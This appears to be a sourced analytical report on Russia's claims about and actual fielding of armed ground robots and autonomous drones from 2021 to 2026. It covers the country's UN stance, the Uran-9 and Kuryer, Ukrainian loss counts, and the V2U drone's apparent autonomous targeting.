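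### Russia's position at the United Nations

The announcement was awkward for Russia's diplomats. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. In these talks, Russia agreed from 2017 that humans must keep control of such weapons but opposed international limits on developing them, according to Defense One (2019). In August 2018 The Moscow Times (2018) quoted an unnamed Foreign Ministry official as saying the technology "doesn't have operational models yet".

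Nadibaidze pointed out that Russia told the UN these weapons belonged to the future, while its defence minister told a Russian audience that factories were producing them. Nadibaidze took this contradiction as a sign that Russian politicians, diplomats and officers were still debating the subject. In another sign of disagreement, TASS reported on 8 June 2021, less than three weeks after the lecture, that Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, had called for considering a ban on certain forms of AI.

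Terminology might explain part of the conflict. The defence ministry's working definition of an "autonomous weapons system", which Nadibaidze reproduces, covers unmanned equipment that works "under remote control by an operator, autonomously" or both. It excludes munitions, so it probably leaves out the Kub and the Lancet. But it includes the Uran-9, even when a soldier steers it and fires every shot. A Russian official could therefore call the Uran-9 autonomous without meaning that it chose its own targets.

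The broad definition does not remove the contradiction. Shoigu said that the robots could fight on their own, which is a claim about what they could do, and he did not use the ministry's term. The definition also conflicts with the Foreign Ministry official's statement in 2018 that there were no operational models, because remote-controlled combat robots plainly existed at the time. Russia's delegates avoided this conflict by asking the UN to discuss only "fully autonomous" systems, but their position was consistent only if Shoigu's robots were not fully autonomous.

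Shoigu's claim, even taken literally, was compatible with Russia's commitment to human control. In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), submitted four months after the lecture, Russia accepted that people must control these weapons but left the method to each state. It said that direct operation was not the only effective form of control, and placed responsibility on the official who gives the weapon its task and orders its use. If an officer sent a robot into a marked area for two hours with orders to attack any tank, the robot would choose its own targets, yet Russia could still describe it as under human control. Shoigu's claim did conflict with the diplomats' position on whether such a robot existed, and the public evidence favoured the diplomats.

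Russia's position had changed little by 2026. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Russia held that humans must answer for the use of lethal force, that each state may decide how, and that existing law is sufficient. At a conference in Geneva that November, Russia refused to let the final text include the word "negotiate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The 128 countries in the convention agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument, which may or may not be binding, and to keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

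## What Russia fielded, from the September 2021 exercise to late 2026

### Robots at Zapad-2021

Less than four months after Shoigu's lecture, the army showed its armed robots at Zapad-2021, an exercise that Russia held with Belarus from 10 to 17 September. On 2 September the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported plans for the Uran-9 to guard warehouses, communication centres and command posts behind the front. The robot's place in the army would depend on how it performed, according to *Dull, Dirty, Not Necessarily Dangerous*, an article from the German defence publisher Mönch.

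The defence ministry described a more ambitious role for the robots on 13 September. According to TASS, Uran-9s at the Mulino range, east of Moscow, fought inside a formation of defending troops and destroyed mock infantry and vehicles 3–5 km away. The Nerekhta, which carried a 12.7 mm machine gun and a grenade launcher, scouted and provided fire support. Near Kaliningrad, a third tracked robot, the Platforma-M, practised fighting in a town. In European Security & Defence, Bendett called the Mulino drill scripted and said very few robots took part.

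According to TASS, the ministry said the Uran-9 and Nerekhta had never before served within regular formations. Shephard Media's *Russia tests new materiel at Zapad 2021 exercise* reported, however, that such robots had already appeared in Syria and at an exercise in 2018. Both accounts can be right because the ministry's claim concerned only regular formations.

People controlled the robots throughout the exercise. The Uran-9's operators sat 1.5 km away, according to Mönch's *Extensive Trials During ZAPAD-21*, and *Zapad military drills showcase Russian unmanned robots' battlefield breakthrough* (Wellman, 2021) described the vehicles as remote-controlled. Shoigu used the same term when he reviewed the exercise, saying that "remote-controlled tracked robots" had done quite well against enemy troops in urban conditions, TASS reported. He was referring to the Platforma-M, but he had good reason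 to mention a robot that fought by itself if the army had brought one.

### Trial service and the May announcement

On 1 October General Oleg Salyukov, the commander of Russia's Ground Forces, told the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that the Uran-9 and the Nerekhta would enter service during 2022. Units would first use them in "experimental military service", and the results would help the army decide how many to buy, according to Cranny-Evans (2021) in Janes. Bendett told Janes that the ministry might treat the Uran-9 as fully expendable in combat, but would then have to find a role in which losing such an expensive vehicle did little damage to the budget.

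Salyukov's statement does not disprove Shoigu's claim about production. The plant had made multiple copies of one design, but the army was still treating those vehicles as a test batch. More than four months after Shoigu announced serial production, the army had not decided how many Uran-9s it needed or formally brought them into service, although Kalashnikov's director had said years earlier that the army had adopted them.

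This also makes the figure of 342 Uran-9s that circulates online hard to believe. Shoigu spoke of "dozens" of strike robots in August 2021, and the army would have had little need for a trial to decide how many to order if it had already received hundreds. If a large order had followed in 2022, some of those vehicles should have turned up in the war.

### The missing Uran-9 and Marker

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, before the planned trials could have got far. The first Russian ground robot recorded there was the Uran-6, an unarmed mine-clearing machine. Shephard Media reported that on 1 April 2022 a source claiming to speak for the self-proclaimed Luhansk People's Republic released a video of army engineers operating one.

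Bendett reviewed Russian and English-language sources up to May 2024 for European Security & Defence and found no sign that Russia had deployed or tested the Uran-9, Nerekhta, Soratnik, Udar or Shturm in the war. A single Platforma-M had appeared in occupied territory in May 2023, probably for a test away from the fighting. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) reported that the Uran-9 and Nerekhta had "disappeared from view". Kohanets wrote in *From Hype to Humiliation* that Russia had not deployed the Uran-9 in Ukraine, despite the claims of serial production.

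The army could have used a few in secret, but that would have been difficult because drones film this front constantly and a 12-tonne robot with a 30 mm cannon is easy to spot.

Drones probably also explain the absence. By 2024 cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, were attacking vehicles up to 10–15 km from the front line. The Uran-9 was large and expensive, and its operators had worked from 1.5 km away at Zapad, a distance that in Ukraine would probably have put their control truck within reach of the same drones.

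Early in 2023 Russian state media announced that Marker, the experimental vehicle that had driven itself 100 km in 2021, would be tested in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. A volunteer group linked to the military would run the test, in a scenario with anti-tank weapons. Bendett found no visible follow-up, even on the pro-Russian channels that had advertised Marker's arrival. That August, state news agencies reported that engineers had taught Marker to find its way through fog and smoke, and to shoot faster and more accurately than a person. By May 2024 it no longer appeared in daily war coverage. Of these reports, the shooting claim comes closest to describing autonomous combat by a Russian ground robot, but it does not establish whether the robot or a person chose the target.

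### The Kuryer

The robots that did reach the front in numbers were small, cheap and mostly new. Russian troops began experimenting with them in 2023, often with modified Chinese machines, and Russian-made models followed in 2024. The best known is the Kuryer ("Courier"), a low tracked platform that can carry cargo or a weapon.

It came from outside the established arms industry. According to Ukrainska Pravda, volunteers from the Siberian city of Ulan-Ude built it and later handed production to a company called NRTK KAPS. Bendett instead named Boris Rozhin, a pro-war blogger with more than 870,000 followers, as the head of the project. Rozhin said the basic platform cost about one million roubles, or $11,000. The Platforma-M reportedly cost six times as much, and the larger pre-war robots cost even more.

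Price mattered because the robots could be lost in one attack. Footage of an early assault, from 29 March 2024, shows several Kuryers attacking Ukrainian positions before FPV drones destroy them. A Russian soldier, possibly describing the same assault, said the robots' machine guns had surprised the defenders and caused casualties. In May an officer asked Putin whether Russia could mass-produce machines like the Kuryer for assault groups, and Putin said yes.

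Troops have since mounted grenade launchers, mine-laying gear, jammers and other equipment on the Kuryer. Fiorenza's *Russia shows more applications of Kuryer UGV* describes videos from spring 2026 of one Kuryer carrying an automatic mortar, another firing a North Korean rocket launcher and a third towing a supply trailer.

Ukrainska Pravda obtained internal Russian military documents, one of which put the average distance a ground robot covered at 3 km a week. The newspaper inferred that the robots mainly carried supplies and evacuated the wounded in rear areas, or cleared mines before an offensive. The documents also recorded overheating, battery and camera failures, and trouble moving in the rain. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Железные пехотинцы* ("Iron infantrymen"), published in October 2026, credited ground robots with up to 90 per cent of supply tasks on some parts of the front. The Russian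 government owns that newspaper, and "some parts" could be a few short stretches, but use may well have grown in the five months between the two articles.

The radio link remains a weakness, as it was for the Uran-9 in Syria. Many Russian robots had relied on Starlink, the American satellite internet service, which gave them a stable connection at any distance. Most units lost access in February 2026 and went back to radio, which hills and Ukrainian jamming can block. Some now relay the signal through chains of repeaters or send a small drone along with the robot. Others steer the robot through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but can snap. In a few cases, soldiers have climbed aboard and driven the robot themselves.

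Nobody outside Russia knows how many Kuryers exist. The People's Front, a pro-war movement, said in October 2024 that more than 50 were in the combat zone, and Russian forces received another ten in June 2025. InformNapalm's *Kurier UGV* (2026), an investigation by a Ukrainian volunteer group, warns against adding these figures together, because the batches may overlap and some robots will have been lost. Pro-war Russian commentators claim that units have received thousands.

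### Counting the losses

Ukrainian loss claims give a rough idea of the scale, but they differ widely.

| Who counted | Period | Russian ground robots | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian defence ministry | 1 January to 23 November 2026 | 4,073 | Destroyed or disabled by drone units, with video |
| Ukrainian General Staff | 2022 to 23 November 2026 | 3,213 | Its own running total |
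| Oryx, a site that tracks equipment losses | Up to spring 2026 | At least 69 | Destroyed in publicly available photos or videos |

The ministry's total comes from Ukrinform's *Підрозділи безпілотних систем цьогоріч уразили понад 4000 російських НРК* (2026). Specialists at Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology platform, checked each video in the army's DELTA combat system. Vivdych (2026) reported the General Staff's lower figure in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*.

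The General Staff's count should be higher than the ministry's, because it covers a longer period and the ministry leaves out robots hit only by artillery or mines. Neither body appears to have explained why it is lower. The most likely reason is that the ministry counts robots "destroyed or disabled", while the General Staff may count only those it considers permanently lost. A Kuryer with a broken track can be towed away, repaired and hit again, which would add two to the ministry's total and perhaps none to the General Staff's. The General Staff may also have begun listing ground robots separately only recently, or it may receive its reports through a different chain of command.

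Oryx's total is far lower because it needs a public image of each loss, and the army probably doesn't publish most of its DELTA videos. By the end of April, the ministry had counted 1,191 hits in 2026 alone.

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's monthly count of Russian ground robots struck by drones fell from 460 in January to 215 in March, then rose to 511 in August, according to its *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). The fall coincided with the loss of Starlink, which may have temporarily kept robots away from the front, though weather and the pace of fighting may also have contributed.

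Even if many of these losses were counted twice, Russia must have obtained thousands of ground robots. The 69 losses Oryx lists alone exceed the highest plausible number of Uran-9s in 2021. Serial production of ground robots is therefore well established by 2026, but much of it consists of cheap supply carriers, some with Chinese parts, rather than the heavily armed machines Shoigu was promoting.

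### A new branch and new announcements

In November 2025 Russia finished forming the Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch of the military for drones, ground robots and unmanned boats. Its priority is aircraft. In *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service expects the reform to produce about 190 battalions, most of them drone units. Plans for ground-robot units are less developed, and the service found these robots mainly in support roles, especially with engineers who lay and clear mines.

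One of two 2026 announcements resembling Shoigu's came in August, when Russian state media reported serial production of robots armed with lasers, without identifying the laser. Defense Express' *russia Claims Serial Production of Laser-Armed UGVs* concluded that it was most likely Ignis, a device mounted on the Kuryer. Ignis is reportedly designed to burn out mines on the ground, although Ukrainska Pravda described it as a weapon against drones. Its claimed range had grown from 200 to 500 metres within a year. If Defense Express is right, the "laser-armed robot" is mainly a mine-clearing tool. Russia claims to have started production, but the announcement is not evidence that it has delivered many of the robots.

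In the second announcement, in October, deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov told Zvezda that the army "should" get crewless tank units, an idea it had just tested on the range during the Centre-2026 exercise. Kommersant's *Минобороны России планирует создать безэкипажные танковые подразделения* (2026) quoted him as saying that crewless vehicles would protect personnel, and paraphrased him as saying that they steer, fire and hit targets as well as ordinary ones. This was a plan, and nothing in the quoted remarks suggests that the tanks would choose their own targets; the description would also fit tanks operated by crews in a bunker.

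At the same exercise, airborne troops parachuted an armed Kuryer, Russia's best-known combat robot, from a transport plane for the first time. InformNapalm reported that operators took control after it landed and used its machine gun to support an assault group. The robot still needed an operator more than five years after Shoigu's lecture.

### What the software does now

Russian ground robots have gained some ability to move on their own. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, current models can return to a set point or continue along a planned route when they lose their signal. The newspaper calls this autonomous, though following a fixed route is closer to automation. This capability would still have helped the Uran-9 in Syria.

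Russia has gone much further with drones. The fullest account is Bondar (2026), *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that draws on Russian sources, interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and technical examinations of captured drones.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
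| Kuryer and similar ground robots | An operator | Returns or follows a planned route if the signal fails |
| Lancet drone | An operator | Helps to guide the final approach |
| Molniya drone | An operator, who locks on to the target | Steers the final approach, even without a signal |
| V2U drone | Probably the drone itself | Navigates, searches for targets and attacks |

The Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, is the most numerous of these. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Its software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, but cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. A person has already picked the target, so the Molniya is not an autonomous weapon in Heyns's sense. The software does overcome jamming in the last seconds of an attack, and every mass-produced version of the drone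 has it.

The V2U is the only one of these systems for which there is substantial evidence of autonomous attack. It carries an Nvidia computer and a neural network trained to recognise objects such as vehicles and people. Examples that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no communication equipment, so no operator could approve a strike or call it off. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

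Bondar also cites an attack in May 2025, in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned course after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then struck. This is weaker evidence of autonomy, because drones recovered in the following weeks still had modems, so an operator could have been involved. The modems missing from other V2Us are stronger evidence, but a drone with no link could also fly to coordinates entered before launch. Together with onboard target recognition, the missing modems make autonomy probable. But the V2U is a small aircraft that appeared about four years after Shoigu's lecture, so it cannot be what he was describing.

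### What happened to the 30 per cent target

The deadline for making robots 30 per cent of Russia's combat power or weaponry passed at the end of 2025. It is unclear whether the defence ministry published a result.

Putin did not mention the target in his opening remarks to the Military-Industrial Commission in April 2025, eight months before the deadline. According to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025), he said that troops had received more than 1.5 million drones the previous year and still needed more. For the future, he stressed unmanned boats, lasers that could shoot down drones, reconnaissance and communication satellites, and AI for command systems, but he did not single out ground robots.

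Whether Putin's figures meet the target could depend on whether FPV drones count as equipment. The forces received just over 4,000 armoured vehicles in 2024 and more than 350 times as many drones, so drones made up far more than 30 per cent of the two combined. But most FPV drones fly once and explode, which makes them more like ammunition, and excluding them could give a very different result. By any method, almost all of the machines counted would be remotely controlled aircraft, whereas the programme's showpiece in 2021 was a 12-tonne vehicle with a cannon.
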